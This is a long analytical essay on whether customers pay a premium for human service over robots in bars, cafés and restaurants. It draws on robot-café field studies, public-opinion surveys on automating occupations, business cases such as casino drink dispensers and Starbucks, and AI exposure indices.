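Customers' first reactions to a robot are a poor guide to how they will respond after many visits. At BonBot, 51 of the 65 customers were there for the first time. They scored 87 out of 100 for excitement about seeing robots in real life, while returning customers scored 68. The returning customers' score is rough because there were only 14 of them, but it matters more to an owner who hopes to use a machine for five years.

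In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) observed repeat visits directly. They built a robot arm that makes coffee and talks to customers using a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and ran it in a university building for three weeks. It received 148 orders from 108 customers, excluding three days with setup errors.

Only 15 of the 108 customers came back, and three enthusiasts made 22 of the 40 return visits. People also talked less when they returned. The robot answered a median of 6 remarks on a first visit and 0.5 on a return visit. It had some conversation with customers on 84 per cent of first visits and 50 per cent of return visits.

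The drop may reflect fading novelty, but the experiment's design may also have exaggerated it. The robot alternated between a sociable style, which included small talk, and a brisk style, in which it started no conversations and ignored remarks that did not seem meant for it. The researchers used only the brisk style in the last week. Return visits come later than first visits, so a larger share of them probably fell in that week, when the robot would have answered fewer remarks however friendly the customer was.

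The robot also often failed to recognize returning customers, which would discourage conversation with a human bartender too. It identified customers by the email address they typed in, and recognized them on only 16 of the 40 return visits. Its most frequent customer came on 12 different days but typed a new string of gibberish each time, so the robot always greeted them as a newcomer.

We also cannot tell whether 15 returning customers is a small number, because Pineda and colleagues did not run a coffee stand with a human barista in the same corridor for comparison.

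The findings on groups may be more relevant to bars. Nearly half of the orders came from customers with companions. The robot answered a median of eight remarks during these orders, compared with two when the customer was alone. Half of the groups kept talking after the coffee was ready, compared with a fifth of the solo customers. The microphone could not distinguish between speakers, so some of these remarks may have been friends talking to each other. Even so, it seems a robot can give a group something to laugh about together. People who go to a bar with friends may also need less company from whoever serves them.

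Some customers don't want a robot to talk to them. One told the robot to stop talking and switched off its speaker, and had also silenced it the day before. Human bartenders can tire customers by talking too, but a good one notices when this happens.

In an earlier study, *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), Lim, Robb and colleagues placed a talking robot head beside a coffee machine in a university common room for six weeks. Fifty-three people signed up, but only 21 completed the questionnaires at both the start and the end. Among those 21, the average score for negative attitudes towards robots was 2.39 out of 5 at the start and 2.40 at the end, so the six weeks had apparently not changed their attitudes.

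Customers rated their satisfaction at 7.25 out of 10 on average, which is fairly high for a robot that apologized about once per conversation. But the drinks were free, up to one a day, and people who disliked the robot could stop using it. The score therefore shows that those who remained were content to order free coffee from a machine, but not how many would have paid for it or chosen a human barista instead.

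Novelty matters most in places with many first-time customers. Suppose people will pay $1 more for a drink from a robot on their first visit and 50 cents less on every later visit. In a tourist bar where 80 per cent of customers are new, the robot brings in an average of 70 cents more per drink. In a local pub where 5 per cent are new, it brings in 42.5 cents less, which leaves only 2.5 cents of the 45 cents the machine saved in the busy-bar example.

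Novelty may make robots look more attractive in these studies than they will be later, but their faults may have the opposite effect. Customers who met a robot that misheard them or forgot who they were might think better of one that did neither. A short trial cannot show which effect is larger.

### From a rating to a price

Even a perfect survey of whether customers prefer a person or a machine would not show an owner which to choose, because it would not measure how much they would pay for their preference. Suppose that in each of two towns, 71 per cent of customers would rather have a person serve them. Those customers would pay at most 10 cents more a drink for this in the first town and at least $2 more in the second. If everybody else is indifferent, the average premium is at most about 7 cents in the first town and at least $1.42 in the second. A machine that saves 45 cents a drink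 would therefore be worth buying only in the first town, even though the survey results would be the same in both.

Ratings are even harder to convert into spending. An acceptance score of 94 has no dollar equivalent, and people can say they will come back without having to do so. The experiment with AI-written stories is a reason to be cautious about such answers, because participants said they preferred human authors but paid as much for the AI's work.

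Pineda and colleagues planned to analyse customers' donations. After serving the coffee, the robot asked for money, either towards its own running costs or for a local charity. They dropped this analysis because too few customers gave anything, which they thought was probably because most people on the campus were students. The donations could not have shown a human premium anyway, because no person made the same request at the same counter.

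An experiment could measure the premium by having a bar sell the same cocktail from a person at one end of the counter and from a machine at the other, and changing the price difference from night to night. If half of the customers choose the person when that costs 50 cents more, half would pay a premium of at least 50 cents. Results at several price differences would show how many customers would pay a large premium and how many only a small one.

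The two queues would have to be equally long, or customers might just be paying for speed. The bar would need to run the experiment for months so that people got used to the machine. It would also have to track regulars who stopped coming and say whether tips count as part of the price.

The studies of robot bartenders, coffee robots and the ice-cream café did not vary prices in this way, so we cannot use them to estimate *h*, the missing value in the cost rule. A large premium on every drink for every customer seems unlikely, though, because more than half of the ice-cream café's customers said they preferred the robot.

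### Which jobs would Americans hand over?

In the October 2025 working paper *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School examined how people's views might change if machines were better than workers. They surveyed 2,357 American adults in a sample that matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation.

In the survey described in *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant rated ten occupations chosen at random from 940, after reading each job's official title and description from O*NET. This produced 23,570 ratings. Participants first said whether AI with its present abilities should assist workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should do those tasks entirely by itself. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that could outperform humans in those tasks at a much lower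 cost.

A majority supported automating about 280 of the occupations (30 per cent) with present AI, and about 550 (58 per cent) with the better and cheaper AI.

*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) found far higher support for AI as an assistant: 94 per cent for present AI and nearly 96 per cent for the advanced version. Presumably, very few people would mind a bartender using a machine to pour measures.

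The 30 and 58 per cent are shares of occupations, not of people. Suppose 45 per cent of raters would automate a certain job today and 55 per cent would if the machine were better. The job moves from the unsupported group to the supported one, even if only a tenth of the raters change their minds. If many jobs were close to the halfway mark, a modest shift in opinion could produce the whole increase.

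The results for any one job are also imprecise, because 23,570 ratings spread over 940 occupations come to about 25 each. If 60 per cent of all Americans would support automating a job, there is about a 15 per cent chance that fewer than half of its 25 raters will. Such errors matter little for the total, since errors in opposite directions tend to offset each other, but they matter a great deal for a single job such as bartending.

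### Objections to performance and objections of principle

Friis and Riley separate two reasons for opposing automation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes the first as concern about AI's performance, including its accuracy, reliability, speed and cost. Someone who objects to a robot bartender because it spills drinks no longer has that reason once the spilling stops. The second is an objection on principle, which remains even if the machine does the job better and more cheaply.

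To measure moral repugnance, Friis and Riley asked participants how far they agreed with seven statements, for instance that they would feel betrayed to discover that AI was doing the job. They averaged the seven answers to get a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral point. They classed a job as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval around its average score was above 4, as permissible if the whole interval was below 4, and as ambivalent otherwise.

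About 12 per cent of the occupations, or some 110, fell in the repugnant group. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest scores:

| Score out of 7 | Job |
|---|---|
| 5.91 | Members of the clergy |
| 5.86 | Childcare workers |
| 5.64 | Couples and family therapists |
| 5.62 | Judges and hearing officers in administrative law |
| 5.52 | Athletes |

File clerks had the lowest score, at 2.17, and switchboard operators scored 2.52.

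Many jobs might have fallen outside the ambivalent group if more people had rated them, because the margin of error would have been smaller. If individual scores for a job typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, an average based on 25 people has a margin of error of about 0.6. A job with an average of 4.5 would then count as ambivalent and one with 4.7 as repugnant.

The survey appears to support Trammell more than Imas, because opposition to automating most jobs seems to weaken as the machines improve. But customers may pay a human premium as a matter of taste, without having either of the two kinds of objection that Friis and Riley describe. A hotel guest could tell them that automating musicians is perfectly acceptable, and admit that a player piano never misses a note, yet still pay more to stay at a hotel with a pianist.

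The survey also measures majority opinion, but a job can survive with much less than majority support. If 8 of every 100 customers at the busy bar refuse to drink in a robot bar, the other 92 don't mind, and the machine attracts no new customers, the owner does better with a bartender.

Strong moral objections may be less useful than they look if people don't act on them when they shop. Someone who thinks a machine should never make art might still buy the cheaper poster. Moral objections are more effective when they become law. Downes and colleagues mention organ sales, which remain banned even though people could make money from them. If a majority had robot bartenders banned, a bar could not install one even if its customers loved them.

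### Where would bartenders fall?

*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* publishes no scores for bartenders, waiters or baristas. The survey's other examples give conflicting clues.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists cashiers among the jobs where the public is ready to accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. This further weakens Ozimek's use of cashiers as evidence for the human touch. O*NET lists taking money among bartenders' most important tasks, so the public seems likely to accept automation of that part of the job.

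The evidence on bakers is more encouraging. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* found that better technology was not enough to win support for automating their work. Customers often never meet the baker, so the baker's company is unlikely to be the reason. They may care that a person does the baking.

Marketing researchers use the term symbolic consumption for buying things partly because of what they express. A handmade birthday cake shows more clearly than a factory-made one that somebody went to some trouble, even if the two taste the same. Riley made the related point that in some markets people care as much about how a thing was made as about a low price.

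The same could be true of a cocktail on an anniversary, though probably not of a lager after work. If customers value having a person make the drink, the extra they pay protects the work of mixing drinks as well as the work of keeping customers company. An owner who advertised hand-mixed cocktails and secretly used a machine would also risk making customers feel betrayed, a reaction Friis and Riley asked about.

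The jobs that the public most wants to keep human tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. A bartender who listens to a customer's troubles is doing emotional labour. But participants judged each job after reading its O*NET description, and O*NET's task list for bartenders concentrates on drinks, payment and checking ages. If the description has the same emphasis, it would have led participants to think of serving drinks rather than talking with customers. A published score for bartenders might therefore understate how much their own customers value them.

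Rating a whole occupation is difficult when its tasks differ so much. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI and why, and found that people used it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic was happy to let AI suggest the key points for a lecture but not to write the lecture. A marketing specialist used it for infographics but not for pictures of products on sale, because customers had to be able to trust those pictures.

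Bar customers may make similar distinctions between tasks. The same person might welcome a machine that pours beer, not care whether one takes the payment, and object to one deciding who has had too much to drink. A single yes or no for the whole occupation would hide these differences, and the owner has to decide task by task.

Friis and Riley also found that the occupations facing the most public resistance to AI tend to have higher wages. They warn that this resistance could add to economic inequality by protecting people who are already better off. Their sample includes clear exceptions, such as childcare, which is badly paid but has one of the highest repugnance scores. Still, low-paid workers cannot count on public resistance to protect their jobs.

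### Machines that nobody has met

The second half of the survey depends on people being able to imagine a machine that outperforms a worker. A machine that outperforms a file clerk is easy to imagine, because it would be faster and make fewer mistakes. It is much less clear what it would mean for a machine to outperform a bartender. Some participants might picture perfect cocktails in ten seconds and forget that bartenders also provide company. Others might try to imagine a machine that is better company than any human, fail, and answer with today's chatbots in mind.

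Trammell's objection to studying billionaires also applies here, since nobody has experience of machines that don't exist yet. People who seem to reject a machine on principle today may turn out to have doubted only its performance, which nobody could test yet. For example, they might say that no machine could ever comfort them, and later find that one can.

Opinion could also move the other way. Riley points out that it is easy to approve of automation as a thought experiment, and that people may be less comfortable when it starts to happen and more is at stake. The survey did not ask participants about automating their own jobs. An accountant who supports replacing bartenders might feel differently after losing their job and applying for work in a bar.

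## What happened when bars, cafés and restaurants installed machines

A business that buys a machine has to live with it, unlike people who approve of one in a survey. Owners have been trying robots in bars and coffee shops for more than a decade. Few publish sales figures, so the best evidence is usually whether they kept the machines and how many people they still employed.

### Robot bars

Makr Shakr built its first robot bartender as a one-off for a Google conference in San Francisco in 2013. People took an interest, and Market Watch's *Rise Of The Robots* lists later machines in Las Vegas, Prague, Amsterdam and London, and on cruise ships. In April 2026 the company introduced a humanoid bartender called Robi, which learns by repeating the movements of a person guiding it remotely. According to Globetrender's *Makr Shakr's Robi humanoid bartender delivers live service* (2026), the company's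 robots have served more than 4.5 million drinks since 2017.

Even if that figure is right, it comes to only about 500,000 drinks a year worldwide. A bartender who serves 30 drinks an hour for 2,000 hours a year serves 60,000, so eight or nine bartenders could have made them all. The best-known maker of robot bartenders has therefore had almost no effect on the number of bartending jobs.

Makr Shakr's most prominent customer may also be losing interest. Royal Caribbean put the company's machine, under the name Bionic Bar, on every new ship for years after the first in 2014. It left the machine off Icon of the Seas (Royal Caribbean Blog, *8 things Royal Caribbean didn't copy from other cruise ships*, 2024). Passengers may have tired of the novelty, or the line may have wanted the space for something else.

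The robot did not replace all the staff, either. Royal Caribbean Blog's *Bionic Bar* describes attendants who clean the bar, restock bottles and deal with minor faults. Passengers pay an automatic 18 per cent gratuity on each drink, which goes to the human bar staff, so the cruise line can't keep it.

The Tipsy Robot opened in a shopping mall on the Las Vegas Strip in 2017 and still had customers in December 2025. Many people came for the spectacle. The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted a description of it as entertainment, "like the Bellagio fountains", and Vital Vegas' *Tipsy Robot’s Automated Bartenders Are a Riveting New Diversion* reported that crowds gathered to watch. Watching is free, and a drink now costs around $20, according to Las Vegas Then and Now.

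The bar employs people to help the robots. Restaurant Business reported that hostesses show customers to the ordering tablets. When the bar opened a second location, a worker, Sabrina Bergman, told NPR (2023) that she set cups upright when the robot knocked them over and topped up drinks it had not filled.

The Tipsy Robot also has human bartenders. In reviews on MapQuest's *Tipsy Robot*, one customer who had been many times praised "Seth and the other bartenders", while another called the place an expensive novelty. A reviewer on MapQuest's *The Tipsy Robot* recommended both the robot and "the human bar". A few reviews are weak evidence, especially as staff may ask happy customers to mention them by name, but they suggest that even here, some people come back for the staff.

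QBIT Robotics, which made the robot in the Tokyo pub, installed it for a three-month trial in 2020. Spence later looked for a report of the outcome and found none. Such gaps are common because reporters often cover a robot's installation but not its quiet removal. Anyone who counts robot bars from news reports will probably overestimate how many lasted.

### The bartenders customers never saw

The clearest job losses came from much plainer machines, the dispensers in casino service bars that mix a drink at the push of a button. Bartenders in these bars work out of the customers' sight, making drinks for cocktail servers to carry to gamblers, and a dispenser can do most of that work.

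In June 2018, the Culinary Workers Union in Las Vegas was close to a strike at 34 casinos and resorts. *Anti-Robot Las Vegas Hotel Workers Prepare to Strike* (Britschgi, 2018) reported that the union wanted compensation and replacement jobs for members who lost work to technology. The new contract required six months' notice of new technology, along with severance pay and healthcare benefits for anyone laid off because of it. That October, the economist Johannes Moenius told GBH (2018) that women would probably lose jobs first. In his study, he expected automation mostly in places that visitors don't see.

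A few months later, MGM Resorts told employees that it might install automatic drinks systems on the Strip, where it was trying to cut costs, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM Resorts may cut some bartender, cashier jobs in Las Vegas* (2019). The union said that about 2,000 bartenders worked at MGM's properties. By 2023 the company had put Smartender machines in many of its service bars. A bartender at its Bellagio casino said in Guszkowski's *In Las Vegas, foodservice workers push back on spread of tech* (2023) that the machines had "pretty much eliminated a lot of our bartender positions there".

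The machines did not always work well. A cocktail server at another MGM casino said that large orders could take up to ten minutes and that pouring from a drinks gun, the old method, was faster. By the time she reached the gamblers, some had left and others were too annoyed to tip. The Nevada Independent's *In Vegas casino union dispute, balancing tech and a personal touch* also reported that under the union's 2023 agreements, someone laid off because of technology after 20 years would receive $40,000. That would add $3.20 an hour to the cost of the robot in the earlier example over its 12,500 working hours. The robot would still be cheaper than the bartender, so a payment of this size is more likely to delay automation than to prevent it.

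Encore Boston Harbor, a casino in Massachusetts, said it installed drink dispensers to speed up service. Eight to ten servers had shared one bartender, and gamblers sometimes waited an hour for a free drink. The casino replaced most of its service bartenders with dispensers that four servers could use at once. About 40 bartenders were affected, and 30 had already accepted other jobs there, according to NBC10 Boston's *Machines Replacing Bartenders to Speed Drinks at Encore Casino*. Many moved to restocking the bars, for higher hourly pay.

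The Encore casino automated the bartending work that customers couldn't see and kept the bartenders who serve them directly, Fox Business reported in *Wynn's Encore casino to install robot bartenders behind-the-scenes*. This fits the idea that a human premium protects bartenders only when customers meet them.

It isn't proof, though, because the two jobs differ in other ways. A bartender at a public bar also takes payment and watches for drunkenness, while at a service bar the cocktail server deals with the customer. The machine could therefore replace nearly all of the service bartender's job but only part of the public bartender's.

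### Robot cafés

Cafe X closed all three of its robot coffee shops in San Francisco and laid off their staff, even though coffee is easier to automate than cocktails and customers often want it in a hurry. Its chief executive said the company had used prototypes in the shops to learn how customers behaved. The company kept newer machines at the San Francisco and San Jose airports and planned to add more in 2020, according to Comunicaffe's *Robotic coffee shop Cafe X closes its three San Francisco location*.

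Airports suit robots because travellers are short of time and many are first-time customers. But the airport machines were also better, so the closures don't show whether location or equipment was responsible. In Brooklyn, BarBot Coffee used an ADAM robot and kept a few employees. "We still need humans to support the whole thing," its operator told Fortune.

The Chinese retailer JD.com opened a newer shop in Beijing on 16 August 2026, with no staff at the counter. That day its robot made 202 coffees in an hour, a Guinness World Record. The robot grinds the beans, adds the milk and puts the cup on a shelf in under 30 seconds, and the customer collects it with a QR code or the last digits of a phone number. People's Daily Online's *北京で「働く」ロボットたち* (2026) reported this four days after the opening, too soon to know whether customers would return.

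The record measures capacity rather than demand, so sales and prices over a year would be much more informative.

### Why did Starbucks hire more people?

Imas begins *What will be scarce?* with Starbucks, which sells a standardized product that machines have been able to make for years. The company tried to run its stores with more equipment and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and hired more baristas. Imas takes this as a sign that customers value human contact.

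Starbucks began developing the Siren System, a set of drink-making machines meant to speed up orders, under its former chief executive Howard Schultz. Brian Niccol, who became chief executive in 2024, said the company had been "removing labour from the stores" in the hope that equipment would make up for it. He concluded that the equipment had not, according to Wealth Professional's *Starbucks pulls back automation plan as sales fall and margins shrink*.

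Starbucks had several other problems at the time. Restaurant Business reported that mobile orders made up 30 per cent of sales and could overwhelm a store at busy times. Fortune (2026) described a large menu, elaborate custom drinks that slowed baristas down, and customers who abandoned orders because of the queues. Some stores had removed their seats. Michelle Eisen of the baristas' union told Fortune (2024) that three people were doing work better suited to six.

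In April 2025, on Starbucks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Niccol announced that the company was pausing the wider introduction of the Siren equipment and planned to spend more on labour. A trial in 700 stores had found that better staffing made service faster and increased the number of orders. Starbucks also brought back comfortable seats and ceramic mugs, and baristas wrote notes on cups.

Starbucks also tested an algorithm for choosing which order to make next, which helped reduce average waits in the test cafés by two minutes. The company kept installing new coffee brewers too, so its reversal applied only to some equipment.

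The extra staff initially reduced profits. Starbucks' operating margin fell to 8.2 per cent in the second quarter of its 2025 financial year, partly because of the hiring, Restaurant Dive reported. By April 2026 the company had spent $500 million on staffing, training and store improvements, according to *Starbucks is winning customers back after investing $500 million in workers* (Wahba, 2026). That is about $50,000 for each of its roughly 10,000 American stores. Baristas cost $30 an hour in pay and benefits, so even if all the money had gone on staff, it would have paid for about four and a half extra hours of work a day in each store for one year.

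Customers did return to Starbucks. In early 2026, sales at its established American stores were 7.1 per cent higher than a year before, and visits were up 4.4 per cent. In the quarter that ended in September, sales at established North American stores rose 7.9 per cent, mostly because spending per order rose 5 per cent. The number of orders rose 2.7 per cent. According to Fast Casual's *Starbucks closes fiscal 2026 with 7.9% North America comp gain* (2026), Starbucks attributed the higher spending to its mix of products, extra food, higher prices and more deliveries, which don't involve meeting a barista.

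New drinks also brought people in, including autumn drinks and matcha, which has become a $1 billion business for Starbucks (Durbin, 2026, *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot*).

Store closures may have made the recovery look stronger too. Starbucks closed 627 stores in North America and Europe in September 2025 and another 250 in North America a year later. Suppose a chain of 100 equally busy stores closes three of them, and half of the customers from the closed stores move to the other 97. Sales at those 97 rise by about 1.5 per cent, even though the chain has lost customers.

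Slow service seems to best explain the original trouble. Wahba reports that the additional workers take orders at the till, make complicated drinks, hand them over and have more time to read the labels correctly. These are mostly ways to make service faster and more accurate. A machine that did the same might have pleased customers just as much, but Starbucks's machines could not do so.

Store design probably mattered to people who wanted to sit down, and a friendlier barista may have mattered to some of them. But about 70 per cent of Starbucks orders are drive-through or mobile, which leaves little time for conversation. Starbucks made so many changes at once that nobody can separate the effect of human contact from the rest. Separating it would require comparing two sets of stores with the same seats, menu and waiting times, one with more machines and the other more people.

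Imas also says Starbucks is rolling back automation, which is only partly true. Fortune (2026) reported that the company gave up an AI tool for counting stock but kept others that help baristas with recipes and equipment. At some drive-throughs, an AI system now enters customers' orders, according to Capital FM's *Starbucks bets on robots to brew a turnaround in customers*. Starbucks has added baristas while automating parts of their work.

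### Tablets cannot carry plates

The restaurant tablet also grew out of a complaint about waiting. In 2007 the restaurant entrepreneur Jack Baum asked a business-school class how diners could pay without waiting for the bill. This led to a company called Ziosk, whose tablets were in 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013 and have since spread to thousands of restaurants, according to Ozimek's essay for EIG.

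Ozimek's figure of 1.9 million American waiters comes from a survey of individuals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers, counted 2.3 million waiting jobs in 2024. Its figure is higher partly because someone who works at two restaurants counts twice. The bureau expects the number of jobs to fall by only 1 per cent over a decade. Ozimek asks whether full automation could cause a larger fall.

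But a tablet automates only ordering and payment. If each table takes up 20 minutes of a waiter's time and a tablet saves five of them, a restaurant with eight waiters could manage with six. If a tenth of all waiters worked in restaurants like this, the national total would fall by 2.5 per cent, which a modest increase in eating out could hide. The national figures therefore can't rule out large job losses in the restaurants that use tablets.

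The objection also weakens Ozimek's example of Olive Garden, which still sends a waiter to take orders. The restaurant needs someone to bring the food anyway, so an extra visit to the table costs very little and is worthwhile even if customers value it only slightly.

A better test would combine the tablet with a robot that carries plates. The Chinese chain Heweilai tried robot waiters costing about $7,000 each in three restaurants. *Useless robot waitstaff force the closure of two restaurants in China* reported that two of the restaurants closed. The third survived after it scrapped all but one of its robots and brought back human waiters. The robots could not reliably do simple jobs like pouring drinks, so customers never got to choose between a person and a competent machine.

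Restaurants may soon be able to replace waiters with robots. People's Daily Online describes a Beijing restaurant where about 20 robots cook some 50 dishes, serve customers and clear up after they leave. This account of what the robots can do comes from the operator, and a restaurant built to show off robots will attract people who want to see them. If ordinary restaurants adopt the same machines, the number of waiters they still employ will be much better evidence of what customers want.

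### One host and several machines

Owners often say they want machines to give their staff more time with customers. Sherif Mityas, who runs the restaurant company Brix Holdings, said he would rather have an employee talk to guests while a robot makes the pizza. At Makr Shakr's own bar in Turin, the robot assembles the drinks and a human bar manager adds the garnish or latte art, according to Globetrender's *Robot Bar Opens in Turin*.

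Having a machine make the drinks can preserve human service and still eliminate jobs. Suppose a bartender spends two minutes on each drink, one making it and one with the customer. The bartender can serve 30 drinks an hour. If a robot makes the drinks, the bartender can serve 60 and give each customer as much attention as before. The table uses the $82,000 Tokyo robot, which can make 60 cocktails an hour and costs $11.56 an hour to run, and a bartender who costs $25 an hour.

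| Drinks an hour | Bartenders without robots | Bartenders with robots | Robots | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −$11.56 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −$11.56 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $13.44 |
| 90 | 3 | 2 | 2 | $1.88 |
| 300 | 10 | 5 | 5 | $67.20 |

The largest bar cuts its bartenders from ten to five without reducing customers' human contact. It would have to sell twice as many drinks to employ ten again. The human premium can't save these jobs unless customers will pay for more of a bartender's time than they get now.

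A small bar can't make this saving because it needs one person however little there is to do, so a robot only adds to its costs. The earlier comparison favoured the machine at quiet bars because it assumed the machine could replace the bartender completely. If somebody has to stay, the jobs most at risk are in large venues with several bartenders on each shift.

Making the drink and talking may also not be fully separate tasks. Many bartenders chat while they pour, so a machine that takes over a minute of pouring may free less than a minute for conversation. Others are too busy to chat and would have more time for customers if a machine helped.

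### Which closures and survivals count?

New cafés and restaurants often fail, whether people or machines serve the customers. If half of all robot cafés closed within five years and half of all ordinary cafés did too, we could not tell from the closures whether the robots helped or hurt. A useful comparison needs similar businesses in similar places, with and without machines.

Cafe X's prototypes and Heweilai's clumsy robot waiters may have failed because they were expensive or bad at the job, and later models can fix both faults. A closure is evidence of a human premium only if the machine worked, cost less than a person, and still lost customers who wanted a human to serve them. None of the closures here clearly meets all three conditions.

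A robot bar's survival can also be misleading. The Tipsy Robot has lasted more than eight years, but it is on a street full of tourists and doesn't depend on repeat visits. Casino drink dispensers are a more serious warning for bartenders, because casinos installed them even though nobody comes to see them.

The Tipsy Robot has both robots and human bartenders, so it could still supply the price comparison that the studies lacked. Its owner would have to publish prices and sales for each, and whether returning customers choose the robots or the bartenders.

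## Whether pay and prestige predict exposure to automation

Casinos have replaced many of their service bartenders with drink dispensers. Yet bartending scores zero on a recent measure of exposure to AI. The measure covers only work that people do with a chatbot, so it doesn't count drink dispensers.

An automation exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a given technology could do or speed up, not how many jobs will be lost. Low pay and modest standing, both of which bartending has, do not reliably go with a low score. In 2013 researchers found that badly paid jobs were the most exposed, but more recent studies, which scored different technology, find that well-paid jobs are.

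### What the scores measure

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to produce the estimates. They expected machines to struggle with perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, with creative work, and with social skills such as persuasion. They classed about 47 per cent of American jobs as high risk, meaning a probability above 70 per cent.

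The people who work alongside bartenders were in that group. Hosts in restaurants, lounges and coffee shops scored 0.97, waiters 0.94 and dishwashers 0.77. The figure for waiters is odd because Frey and Osborne had labelled waiting tables as a job that computers could not do. On the features in their model, it had more in common with jobs they had labelled as ones computers could do.

Newer scores start from individual tasks. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated each task in O*NET by whether a large language model could help somebody do it at least twice as fast. A task scored 1 if the model alone could provide that speedup, 0.5 if it needed extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

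Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, combined those ratings with records of what people use Claude for. Their 2026 measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Uses in which people hand Claude the whole task count in full, and uses in which Claude assists them count half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. A job split equally among four tasks would score 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5 per cent, if people handed one to Claude, got its help with another and did the other two unaided.

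Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75 per cent. Bartenders score zero because bartending tasks turned up too rarely in the records to count. Cooks, dishwashers, lifeguards and others also score zero, and together with bartenders they make up 30 per cent of workers. A chatbot can still be useful behind a bar, since one of the bartender's tasks in O*NET is creating drink recipes, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

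Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, use drink recipes to explain how O*NET sorts tasks into broader activities. Inventing a cocktail falls under "thinking creatively", which accounts for 15 per cent of the conversations with Claude that they studied, more than any other activity. Scoring jobs by activity might therefore show bartenders to be somewhat exposed, while scoring them by task would show almost no exposure.

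Even two scores based on the same company's data may not be comparable. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns define exposure as an occupation's share of all conversations with Claude, which gives computer programmers a score of 6.7 per cent. Anthropic's figure of 75 per cent for programmers is the share of their work that Claude covers.

### Safe from software, exposed to robots

Chatbot records don't capture automation by machines that move. In 2023, experts at the Pew Research Center expected AI to greatly affect the operation of vehicles and other equipment, but Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns matched no conversations with Claude to that activity. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, so a taxi driver can score zero for the main part of the job on a measure based on chatbot use and still be competing with a machine.

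Two other scores show the same divide. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, uses a score that Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The score is higher for occupations whose work people often bring to Copilot and Copilot does successfully. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them unaided and how much harm a mistake could cause.

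The table shows both beside Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Copilot scores tend to be lower than the others. The highest among the jobs Broady and colleagues list is 0.49, for interpreters and translators.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne | Copilot score | Gao and Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
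| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.69 |

Washing dishes and laying concrete look highly exposed in the first column, while editing and mathematics look safe. The other two columns show roughly the reverse. Restaurant and lounge hosts score high on both Frey and Osborne's measure (0.97) and the Copilot measure (0.37), probably because much of their work is giving people information and managing bookings.

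Bartenders wash glasses, as dishwashers do, and advise customers, as hosts do. A single exposure score for the whole job therefore depends heavily on which tasks the method includes and how much weight it gives them.

Gao and Huang come closest to the decision an owner has to make, because they consider the consequences of AI's mistakes. An activity that AI does very well scores 1 if mistakes have minor consequences, no more than 0.3 if a mistake could bring a lawsuit, and 0 if it could injure or kill somebody. A task gets the score of its lowest-scoring activity. Suppose AI could do everything involved in serving a drink, including judging whether the customer has had too much. If a misjudgement could lead to a lawsuit against the bar, the whole task would score no more than 0.3, and the owner would still want a person to check the machine's decisions.

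Gao and Huang chose these caps, but the order of occupations hardly changed when they tried stricter and looser ones. They also asked 31 experts to rate a sample of the activities. For the activities where the language models' risk ratings differed most, the experts in law and management rated the risk 0.35 points higher than the models did on the five-point scale. Gao and Huang did not raise the models' ratings to match, because the caps already penalize risky work.

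None of these scores measures whether customers want a person. Frey and Osborne treat social skill as hard to automate, so a job would become more exposed if a machine learned that skill, even if nobody wanted to talk to the machine. Machines may be learning it. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which several chatbots averaged 82 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people. But hotels kept their pianists even though a player piano could replace them. In the cost rule, an exposure score helps to show whether a machine could do the work at all, but it doesn't estimate *h*, the human premium.

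### Two ways that pay could matter

Higher pay gives an owner more to gain from replacing a worker, but only if a machine can do enough of the work. If the worker costs *w* an hour, the machine costs *c* an hour, and the machine frees a share *a* of the worker's paid time, the owner saves *aw* − *c* an hour. The machine therefore saves money when *w* is greater than *c*/*a*.

The $82,000 robot from the earlier example costs $11.56 an hour. If it can do the whole job, it saves money when the worker costs more than that. The threshold rises to $23.12 an hour if the robot can do half the job, and to $115.60 if it can do only a tenth. Replacing a bartender at $25 an hour would save money in the first case, barely in the second and not in the third.

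Software is cheap enough to pay for itself even in jobs where it does only a little of the work. A program that costs 50 cents an hour and frees a tenth of an analyst's time pays for itself if the analyst costs more than $5 an hour, and almost any office worker costs more than that.

Exposure scores are closer to *a* than to the saving. Higher scores for well-paid jobs mean that machines can do more of the work in those jobs, and high pay adds a separate incentive to automate them. Schaal (2025) notes in passing in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* that the rise in American wages after the pandemic gave firms a stronger reason to automate.

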